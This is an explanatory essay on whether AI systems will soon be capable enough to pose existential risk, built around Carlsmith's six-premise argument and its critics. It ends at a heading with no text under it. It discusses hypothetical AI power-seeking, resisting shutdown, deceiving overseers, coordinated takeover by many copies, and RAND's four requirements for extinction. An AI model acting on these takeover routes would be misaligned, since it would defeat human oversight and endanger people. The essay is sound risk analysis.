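# Will AI systems soon be capable enough to pose an existential risk?

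## The claim and the argument it supports

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so would a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens next. Some philosophers and AI researchers think advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe. One of their main arguments is that power will tend to be useful to systems that pursue goals, whatever those goals are, much as money is useful to people with very different plans. If the systems are capable enough, and their goals differ from those their makers intended, they might take so much power that humanity never gets it back.

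None of that can happen until someone can build such systems and pay for them. The capability premise is the claim that building them will become possible and financially feasible within a stated time.

### Six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Joseph Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. In plain words, and with the probability he gave to each, the premises are these:

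1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway (40%).
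4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Carlsmith's probability for each premise after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true. For example, the 80% is his probability that strong incentives will exist, given that people can build APS systems. The sixth premise is also uncertain, because the AI systems that displaced humanity might go on to make a good future. Carlsmith doubts that they would, but gives it a 5% probability.

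### What counts as an APS system

Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war and politics. Many smaller systems working together also qualify if they more or less fully automate the tasks in question. This standard is lower than human-level AI or superintelligence. Carlsmith chose it because he wanted a condition that dangerous systems would have to meet, and he accepted that some systems meeting it might not be very threatening. The low standard makes premise 1 easier to believe and the later premises harder to believe.

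Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A clear example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Carlsmith also counts AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, and the later MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves. He counts various self-driving cars too, but with less certainty. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling down hills do not qualify. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm but has no model of the room to plan with.

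Language models were harder to classify in 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, could write a business plan on request. But writing out a plan is different from selecting outputs because they promote an objective, and Carlsmith thought GPT-3's outputs could not show whether it did anything like the latter internally. He counts a system as a planner if what it does is close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. It does not need to contain an explicit formula for its objective or have any aims between tasks.

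Strategic awareness is more demanding. The models that a system plans with must be broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. For example, the system should be able to work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it should use the same models when it plans. AlphaGo plans very well but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars probably lack it too, since they combine a route map with short-range predictions about traffic.

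The definition includes planning and awareness because the rest of the argument depends on them. A system that cannot represent the benefits of power, or cannot act on that knowledge, has no instrumental reason to seek power, even if it is very good at chemistry.

### Subjective probabilities and median dates

Carlsmith's percentages are subjective probabilities, so each measures how confident he is in a claim. Someone who gives a claim a 65% probability should consider odds of a little under 2 to 1 in favour about fair. Nobody can check such a number against a frequency, because the period up to 2070 will happen only once. But readers can examine the reasons for it and how much it changes when the forecaster reconsiders.

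Forecasts sometimes change a lot. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. The writer had previously estimated around 15%, and described these guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable".

Other forecasts give a median date, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that its member Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

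A median date doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread, and it isn't necessarily the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2028 and 10% to each of the next three years, and spreads the remaining half over the later decades and "never". Her most likely year is 2028, but her median is the end of 2031. People can easily confuse the two in public discussion, and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is an example. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, 2027 was the team's "most likely" guess for fully autonomous coding, and some members expected it to take longer.

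"Median" can also describe a group's answers. The median answer in a survey is the middle one when all the answers are in order, and it can be a probability or a date.

### Where the 65% comes from

Carlsmith said that his 65% for premise 1 came from his own view of where AI was heading, informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. He did not derive the figure, and most of his report is about the later premises, but he did offer three data points.

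One was a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which takes the human brain as an anchor and extrapolates from trends in machine learning. It put the probability of "transformative AI", roughly AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, at more than 65% by 2070. Another came from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. In April 2021, its forecasters' median probability of parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040 was 54%, and their median date for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence was 2038.

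The last was a 2017 survey of experts. They gave a median probability above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording, that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. But they gave 3% or 10% for the full automation of labour by the same year. Carlsmith called their views notably inconsistent and advised against giving the specific numbers much weight.

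None of these forecasts is about APS systems. Doing every task better than human workers is harder than doing some powerful tasks better, so one might expect APS systems to come sooner. But a machine might do every task better without the strategic awareness that an APS system needs. The evidence is also thin: a colleague's model, a crowd forecast, and a survey whose answers varied widely with the wording. It doesn't rule out an estimate of 45% or 80%.

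The data points support a weaker claim better. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but thought that anything less than about 10% would be "weirdly confident". The reasoning is that a low probability is itself a bold forecast. Someone who gives 5% is 95% sure that nobody will learn to build such systems at a feasible price within half a century. The difficulty of forecasting cannot justify that much confidence, because it is a reason to avoid very low probabilities as well as very high ones.

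Carlsmith's first premise is less specific than his full argument, because it allows for many kinds of system and nearly five decades. A sceptic might object that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong and so should get a low probability by default, but this objection is stronger against all six premises together than against the first alone. Carlsmith himself shares some of this doubt, and says that his whole argument looks like "a very specific way things could go".

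### How the premise enters the total

To get an overall probability, Carlsmith multiplied:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

That is about a 5% chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He would add a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that do not fit the premises, such as one caused by a power-seeking system that falls short of the APS definition.

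The estimate is the probability of premise 1 multiplied by the other five probabilities, whose product is 0.079. Someone who gives premise 1 only 10% therefore gets a total of 0.8%, and someone who is certain of it gets about 8%. On these numbers, certainty that the capability premise is true would raise the estimate by roughly half, but the most likely outcome by far would still be no catastrophe of this kind.

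This calculation is only a sketch, because it holds the other five numbers fixed. Carlsmith chose them on the assumption that APS systems become feasible at some point before 2070, whether in 2030 or 2069, so learning that the systems will arrive early could change them. When he discussed premise 3, he counted having fifty years to work on controlling AI objectives as a reason for hope, and early arrival would remove most of that time. Governments and companies would also have less time to learn from small failures. If this raised the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 60%, certainty about premise 1 would bring the total to about 12%, not 8%.

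Early arrival may also reduce the risk somewhat, because systems that arrive soon are more likely to resemble present ones, which gives researchers a better chance to study the problem in advance. The 8% figure reflects neither effect.

Multiplying premises can distort the estimate. People find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, so they may treat the premises as less connected than they are. Anyone reluctant to give high probabilities will also reach a lower total when there are more premises to multiply. As a check, Carlsmith tried a three-premise version and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six. With low and high values for each premise, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

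Carlsmith soon raised his central estimate. *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, from a talk he gave in March 2022, puts it above 10%, as does a note he added to the report that May. He had become more worried about premises 2 to 5 in particular. A change to premise 1 alone could not explain the increase, since even certainty about it yields only 8% on the old numbers. He also told the audience that, depending on his mood, his estimate could be 40% or higher, or quite low.

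In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He wrote this while announcing that he was about to join one of those companies. His estimate gives no time frame and covers more than the six premises, so it is not a straightforward update of the 5%.

### What the premise leaves open

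Even if premise 1 is true, it does not follow that anyone will deploy APS systems, that deployed systems will seek power, or that they will succeed if they try. Businesses might find that collections of specialised systems without strategic awareness work just as well. Developers might succeed in training their systems not to seek power. Failures might be serious but still small enough for people to contain and correct.

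Open Philanthropy asked a dozen outside readers to review the report, and Carlsmith (2021) tabulated their probabilities in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The reviews show that people who agree about premise 1 can still disagree widely about the overall risk. Kokotajlo gave premise 1 a probability of 77% and the philosopher David Thorstad gave it 75%, but their overall probabilities of catastrophe by 2070 were 65% and 0.00002%, respectively. They disagreed most about what happens once APS systems are feasible. For example, Kokotajlo put premise 3 at 75%, and Thorstad put it at 0.1%.

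Rejecting premise 1 has a bigger effect than accepting it. Carlsmith says he would be a lot less worried if he learned that any of his premises was false, "at least for the next half-century". The time limit matters because a premise that is false of 2070 could still be true of 2100.

### How soon is "soon"?

Carlsmith picked 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see the claims proved right or wrong. He notes that the main arguments do not require any particular date. Other authors have been vaguer about the date or have had quite different dates in mind.

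Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, compressed the argument into four steps. The first is that some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk "in the not-too-distant future". She gives no year. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, write that people "may soon" share the world with highly capable thinking machines, and explain "soon" in a footnote that cites one forecast of 2047 and another of 2032. Holden Karnofsky, who drew on the same Open Philanthropy research as Carlsmith, called his essay series *Most Important Century*. The AI Futures Project discusses dates a few years away.

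These are different claims that need different evidence. A person can consistently think that APS systems are almost certain to be feasible by 2100, likely by 2070 and unlikely by 2030. A year of slow progress would be strong evidence against a forecast that they will be feasible by 2030, but hardly any evidence against the same forecast for 2100.

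## How capable an AI system would have to be

Forecasts of advanced AI use different thresholds, and the predicted dates can be years apart. Carlsmith's premise is about APS systems, surveys of researchers usually use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the AI Futures Project has its own series of milestones. We can't infer much about existential risk from any of these dates without knowing how the threshold relates to danger.

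### Six thresholds

A capability threshold is necessary for existential risk if no AI system below it could permanently take power from humanity. It is sufficient if systems that reach it could do so, supposing they tried. Carlsmith had never heard of a good threshold that was both necessary and sufficient, and he doubted one exists.

| Threshold | What it requires | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
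| APS system | Beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power; plans; understands what power would do for it | Nearly | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI | No | No, but might soon lead to something that is |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Human level or above across most cognitive work; definitions differ | No | Perhaps, with enough copies |
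| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | Perhaps, if it can get physical work done |
| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No | Probably, once there are enough machines |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | Probably, but critics dispute it |

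APS comes closest to being necessary for existential risk, because Carlsmith deliberately set the standard low, but it isn't sufficient. A system that can plan, is strategically aware and hacks better than any human would qualify even if it were bad at everything else, and people could probably contain it. APS isn't strictly necessary either, because systems without strategic awareness could be given so much authority that people could never take it back. The abilities that meet the standard also change, because the tasks that bring power depend on society and technology. Hacking, for example, brings more power as more of the economy runs on networked machines.

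AGI is hard to place because people use the term in many ways. Carlsmith noted that it can refer to an ability to learn tasks, human-level performance, or just "the big AI thing". On a modest definition, a system as good as an average office worker at all desk work would be an AGI. It wouldn't beat the best humans at anything, so a single copy would fall short of the APS standard.

SAR concerns only one occupation. Scientific research is on Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power, so a superhuman AI researcher probably has advanced capability in his sense. But it could be excellent at designing AI and poor at strategy or persuasion. Forecasters care about SAR mainly because such systems might build far more capable ones. SAR isn't necessary for existential risk, since human researchers could build a dangerous system without first automating their own jobs.

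TED-AI covers only cognitive tasks, while HLMI also covers physical ones. Machines at the HLMI level could mine ore, repair power stations and build more machines, so in principle they could manage without people. A TED-AI could design a power station but would still need people or robots to build it. Of the more precise thresholds, Carlsmith prefers something like HLMI, but he did not think the threat requires it, since an AI system could be dangerous while people are still better at some physical work.

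He had a different complaint about "transformative AI", which people define by its impact. Permanently disempowering humanity would be a large enough impact to qualify, but that is the outcome in question, so a threshold defined by it doesn't help predict it.

The danger would probably begin between the point when APS systems become feasible and the point when HLMI does. If those dates were 2030 and 2045, someone who watched only the HLMI forecast could expect the danger many years too late.

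### Three routes to power

How high the bar is also depends on how AI systems would get power. Bales and colleagues describe three routes.

One route is superior ability, or "supercapability", a word they think fits better than "superintelligence". The systems would only have to be very good at tasks that are useful for gaining power, such as developing military technology or making money on the stock market. They would not have to be conscious, have humanlike desires or have a unified general intelligence. This route requires the most capable systems, because a few of them would have to outdo all the people and institutions that might resist them.

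People might also hand power to AI systems because the systems do useful work. Bales and colleagues give the example of armed forces that let AI control their drones. A system only has to be good enough for people to prefer relying on it, and that could be well short of superhuman. Armed forces might accept an AI pilot that is slightly worse than a human one if it costs a hundredth as much. But people can often take back the power they hand over, so this leads to catastrophe only if they lose the ability or the will to do so.

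The remaining route is through numbers, or "supernumerosity". Software is easy to copy, so one capable system could soon become a great many. If the copies cooperated, they might together have a lot of power even if none was smarter than a smart human.

Rapid enough progress could produce AI systems that are both highly capable and numerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a future in which AI systems can outsmart people and their total cognitive capability far exceeds humanity's.

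### How many copies could run

Holden Karnofsky worked out an example of the numbers route in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He asked whether AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if, for some reason, people kept designing systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. The systems in his example have no bodies or superhuman abilities, and each can do roughly what a person can do when working remotely from a computer.

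Karnofsky expected such a system to cost far more to train than to run. He took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's brain-based model, which Carlsmith had also used. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy would run on 10¹⁴ operations per second. Then:

10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to train such an AI system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky expected the number to grow as the copies earned money to rent more hardware and found ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

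The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the machines used for training could run 300 million copies. If it took three months, the machines must have been four times as fast, so they could run over a billion.

Both inputs are assumptions. Karnofsky explained in a note that 10¹⁴ is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate for running a system, and that 10³⁰ is about ten times her central estimate of the computing power available for training in 2036. He chose them to describe a world where the technology arrives fairly early, and wrote that her central assumptions would give even more copies. This holds only if training also takes far more computing power. If running a system takes 10¹⁵ operations per second and training still takes 10³⁰, the number of copies drops to 30 million.

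The training figure is the more doubtful one today. Karnofsky called 2036 "soonish", but some forecasters now expect very capable systems well before then, in which case developers would have less computing power to train them. If training took 10²⁸ operations, the same calculation would give about 3 million copies. That would still be comparable to the number of people in the US armed forces, but far fewer than the human population.

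The figure for running the system is at least plausible for a language model. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter (a number it learns in training) for each token, or fragment of text, it produces. A model that used a trillion parameters per token and produced 50 tokens a second would therefore need about 10¹⁴ operations per second.

It is less clear that one copy would do as much work as one person. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, so producing a good answer can take many more tokens than the answer contains. On the other hand, a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a copy that matched a person's speed and never stopped would do the work of more than four people.

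A bigger weakness is the inference that AI systems would be powerful because they were numerous. Rival companies and governments might use their AI systems to keep one another in check. Karnofsky replied that this would not help if the AI systems had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate against them. That is true, but he had asked readers to assume both conditions at the start. If the copies mostly did what their owners wanted, 300 million of them would be a very large workforce and no threat to humanity as a whole. His calculation is best read as an argument that AI systems that were already hostile and united would not need to be superintelligent to be dangerous.

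### RAND's study of extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, started with human extinction rather than a level of capability, and asked what an AI system would need to cause it. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They did not ask whether AI would try to kill everyone or count the collapse of society as extinction.

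RAND examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate overheating of the planet. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes its findings on each.

To start a nuclear war, an AI system would need a role in decisions to use nuclear weapons, the ability to deceive the people who make those decisions, or unauthorised access to the weapons. RAND found no plausible way for such a war to end in human extinction. According to Vermeer, some people would most likely survive even if all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads exploded.

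RAND found pathogens harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI system would therefore have to do much more than start a pandemic. It would need human helpers or versatile robots for the physical work, and it would have to keep operating after its human maintainers were gone so that it could reach isolated survivors. RAND could not determine whether this was likely, but did not rule it out.

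Overheating the planet would require manufacturing chemicals on an enormous scale, and the AI system would have to hide its purpose and effects. RAND's researchers judged that such warming could make the Earth uninhabitable, which might falsify their hypothesis, but they were unsure what AI would contribute.

They drew up four requirements from the three scenarios. The AI system would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. Vermeer wrote that an attempt would fail if any of the four was missing. He concluded that extinction would be very hard to achieve but not impossible, and thought it plausible that someone could build a system that met all four, perhaps unintentionally.

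Of RAND's requirements, only the ability to persuade or deceive is a purely cognitive capability. An objective is not a capability, and control over physical systems and survival without maintainers depend partly on what people have built and connected. A TED-AI might therefore not meet the last two requirements, while machines at the HLMI level would come much closer to meeting them.

The study is good evidence that killing everyone is harder than people may assume, at least by the methods it covers. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a superintelligent system would not have to limit itself to those methods. That may be true, but the objection is hard to weigh when nobody can say what the other methods are. Several readers of the reply asked for a concrete example.

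### Is intelligence the same as power?

RAND's requirements point to the more general objection that a system can be extremely intelligent and still have little power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are its best-known proponents. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would transform the economy and society over decades, with people and organisations holding most of the control.

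In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. A system cannot escape these limits by improving itself, because a better design does not give it a medical licence, a factory or a government's trust. They therefore consider capability thresholds necessary for large effects, but not always sufficient. The subtitle of another of their essays, *AGI is not a milestone*, is "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". They also think the limits *should* be external, so their claim is partly advice about how to keep AI safe.

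Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can get far ahead of people at many of the tasks that matter for power. Massive computation gives machines a decisive advantage in chess, but they think trained teams with simple tools can already forecast elections close to the limit of what anyone could predict. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than such teams at forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes more from tools and training than from biology, and that people will have AI as a tool. Experiments can test their predictions. If they are right, AI has less scope to gain power through superior ability than it appears, but the other two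 routes remain open.

Two practical limits strengthen the objection. AI systems run on chips, electricity and cooling equipment that human workers make and maintain. RAND's researchers thought this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down if a pandemic killed enough people. AI systems also can't learn everything by thinking. New drugs, materials and machines need tests in the real world, and faster reasoning wouldn't speed up the growth of cells. An AI system might choose its experiments better and run many at once, but it would still need laboratories and time.

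The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) similarly argued in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that intelligence alone does not make people powerful: "The physicists are not running the world." Political leaders are powerful because many people accept their authority and work with them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Patel thinks automated firms are more likely to outcompete everyone else in ordinary business than a single AI is to outthink everyone.

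Carlsmith accepts part of this. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled them, and an uneducated human alone in the wild might do worse than a chimpanzee. The most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology. But AI systems could also form groups and develop technology, so while Patel's examples are evidence against the idea that a lone genius could gain power, they do little to weaken the argument from numbers.

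People who believe the risk is real also argue that a limit on AI's power may lie far above human level. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that greater intelligence does not always bring greater power, but denies that the bottlenecks would stop AI near the human range. This is a fair reply to the claim that they must, though it does not show how far above that range the limits are.

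### Losing control without extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to RAND was that an AI system could take control without killing everyone. Its reply gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or roughly 0.01%. The country then surrendered. Once in control, an AI system could take as long as it needed to do anything else.

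The example shows that conquerors don't have to kill most of the people they conquer. But Germany had an army in the country to make the threat believable and enforce the surrender, and the occupation ended after five years because other armies defeated Germany. An AI system would need some equivalent of that army and would have to keep control permanently. So the bar is lower than RAND's, but perhaps not by as much as the 0.01% figure suggests.

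Still, the difference weakens the argument from dependence on human industry. An AI system that killed everyone would lose the workers who keep the power on, but one that took control and left people alive could keep them working until robots could replace them. Another RAND paper, on robotics, warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Karnofsky adds that AI systems without bodies could pay or persuade people to act for them, and could use human allies to secure servers that nobody else could shut down. He admits that the details are speculative. His scenario also requires the AI systems to go undetected or undefeated for long enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor's external limits would matter most during that time.

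AI systems would not need to be able to seize power if people handed it to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could displace people step by step from the systems that run society, until people permanently lost their influence. It would be enough for AI to be cheaper or better than people in one role after another, and no system would need to be superhuman at strategy.

This reply accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how AI affects society, including that change comes through deployment and takes time. It disagrees with them about whether people would use that time to keep control or would decide at each step that giving up a little more was worth it. Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes AI systems gaining power from humans losing it, and asks whether one would lead to the other. A company that lets AI run its factories has given it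 a lot of power, but the owners may still be able to switch it off. Gradual disempowerment becomes an existential catastrophe only when nobody can reverse it, and capability alone does not determine when that happens.

### Capable AI in human hands

An AI system that never sought power could still help a person take it or cause destruction on a huge scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry that people could turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. In the first case, the AI system needs no objectives or strategic awareness, because the person using it has both. It might only need to be very good at one dangerous task, a possibility that AI companies' danger thresholds also cover. Existential risk from AI in general therefore doesn't require a system that meets the APS standard.

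The argument from deliberate misuse is different from Carlsmith's, and Bales and colleagues also set it aside. Carlsmith's argument depends on how hard it is to build AI systems that do not seek power in unintended ways. A misused system does what its user wants, so preventing unintended power-seeking would not help. The danger depends on who has access, what they intend and whether others can stop them.

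The outcome might also differ from the one in Carlsmith's fifth premise, where more or less all of humanity loses power to AI, because a dictator who used AI to rule the world would still be human. The dictator's rule would be an existential catastrophe only if it destroyed humanity's long-term potential. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses a borderline case, in which a stable global dictatorship has only a tiny chance of ever falling. Humanity would technically keep its potential but lose most of the value it could expect from the future.

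Carlsmith thinks harm from AI systems that do not seek power would be easier to contain, because those systems would not resist when people tried to stop them. This is somewhat reassuring about accidents, but much less so about misuse, because the person using the system might resist.

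## Arguments about whether such systems can be built at all

A few critics think, for mathematical reasons, that nobody will ever build a machine that reaches these thresholds. A larger group thinks machines could reach them, but not through language models, the technology in which AI companies have invested most.

### The argument from the brain

The main reason to think a machine could do what human minds do is that brains already do it, and brains are physical objects with tight limits. Carlsmith lists some of these limits: a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, has to fit inside a skull, and runs on roughly 20 watts, about what a phone charger supplies. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at most a few hundred metres a second.

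Machines need not share the human brain's limits. A 2-gigahertz chip cycles about ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and light carries signals about a million times faster than nerves do. A computer can fill a warehouse, and people can copy or edit its software. Carlsmith infers that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". He expects that people will eventually be able to create agents that rival or exceed those abilities, unless a catastrophe, a deliberate choice or some other disruption stops the science.

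The human brain is stronger evidence that machines could match people than that they could surpass them. It shows that some arrangement of matter can do science and plan wars on 20 watts, but not that a better arrangement exists. Speed alone is not enough to produce one, since computers were far faster than neurons for decades before they could write a passable paragraph. But if a program did match a person, its owners could run it on more and faster hardware, which nobody can do with a brain.

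Some philosophers doubt that "more intelligent than humans" means anything, because intelligence consists of many abilities with no single scale. Carlsmith replies that houses also differ in many ways, yet a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. His own premise doesn't require a single scale, since an APS system only has to outperform people at particular tasks.

There is no known barrier in principle to building such systems, but that is not enough to predict when anyone will succeed, at what price, or by what method. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion releases energy, yet physicists have been trying to build a commercial fusion power station since the 1950s and have not succeeded.

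### Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think there is a barrier in principle. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue as follows, in slightly simplified form:

1. AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
2. The only way to engineer such an intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
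3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

A complex system, in the technical sense used here, gains and loses parts, draws in energy that keeps it from settling into equilibrium, and can turn tiny differences in its starting conditions into large ones later. The weather and the stock market are standard examples. Landgrebe and Smith say their conclusion holds for any AI software anyone might invent, and that engineers will never build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Their second edition (Landgrebe and Smith 2025) keeps the core argument unchanged.

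In a review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon points out that most complex systems cannot be solved exactly, and neither can much simpler ones, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity (Simon 2023). NASA still hit an asteroid with a spacecraft because its approximations were good enough. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a model can be adequate without being exact, so to defend their claim about complex systems, they have to show that nobody will ever find a good enough approximation of a mind. This is much harder than showing that nobody has found one yet.

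In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) notes how often Landgrebe and Smith write of "existing" or "known" mathematics, and concludes that they have at most shown AGI to be impossible in practice with current techniques. Landgrebe and Smith answer in their book that a way around the obstacle would take discoveries more far-reaching than the differential calculus. They may be right, but needing a major discovery doesn't make AGI impossible, since people have made such discoveries before, including the calculus. The comparison with perpetual motion fails because a well-tested physical law rules out perpetual motion, and Rapaport finds no equivalent proof about minds.

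The weakest step, though, is the claim that engineers would have to emulate the brain. As Rapaport says, most AI researchers want a program that gets the same results as a mind, and it can get them by different means. Simon makes a related point about hurricanes: forecasters may never be able to predict exactly where a particular hurricane will come ashore, but they can build a model storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Uploading a particular person's mind might require a model that is accurate for that individual, but building a machine with human-level intelligence requires at most a model that behaves as minds generally do.

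Developers already build AI systems without a model of the brain. They train a network on large amounts of data, adjusting its parameters to improve its outputs, and they often can't predict what the finished system will do. Landgrebe and Smith knew that this approach had worked for AlphaGo, but argued that it works only in closed settings with fixed rules. Their claim became harder to believe after the release of ChatGPT. The second edition of their book still has a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language", although language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. The capability premise concerns what systems can do, so it doesn't depend on whether the models understand what they write.

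Landgrebe and Smith also argue that an intelligent system has to act in a world full of complex systems, which people can cope with but software cannot. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, replies that people don't cope as well as someone with accurate models of storms and markets would, and that if coping only means getting by with rough models, a computer can have those too. The best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes, for example, are flawed computer models.

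Even if AGI were impossible, the capability premise could still be true. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AI can outperform people along "narrow lanes", and hacking might be one of these. They deny that a machine could have a will of its own, but Carlsmith's definition of planning doesn't require a will.

### What language models are said to lack

A more common objection is that large language models are the wrong method. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award in 2018 and helped invent the neural networks behind modern image recognition, considers them a dead end. LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, which is developing "world models" meant to learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions.

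Yann LeCun said in Seoul in October that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He takes this as evidence that the real world is harder for machines than language is. He argues that predicting the next word works well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but most events in the world are much less predictable.

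In November he added a calculation, which 杨 (2026) sets out in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried about two megabytes a second:

30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 90 terabytes

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

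By these figures, a small child has seen about as much data as the largest models were trained on, and those models' training text includes nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests. Bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn, since one second of looking at a wall is much like the next. Children who are born blind take in far less data and still grow up as intelligent as other people. They touch things, move around and learn what follows from their actions, so LeCun may be right that experience of the world matters, even if the volume of data doesn't. But developers now train their leading models on images and recordings as well as text, and let them practise tasks and learn from the results.

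LeCun also thinks machine intelligence is possible, and he is trying to build the systems he says language models can't become. If he is right about language models and succeeds with world models, the capability premise will still come true, though perhaps later. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried about human extinction, but a limit on language models can't justify that by itself.

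### The mathematical results of 2026

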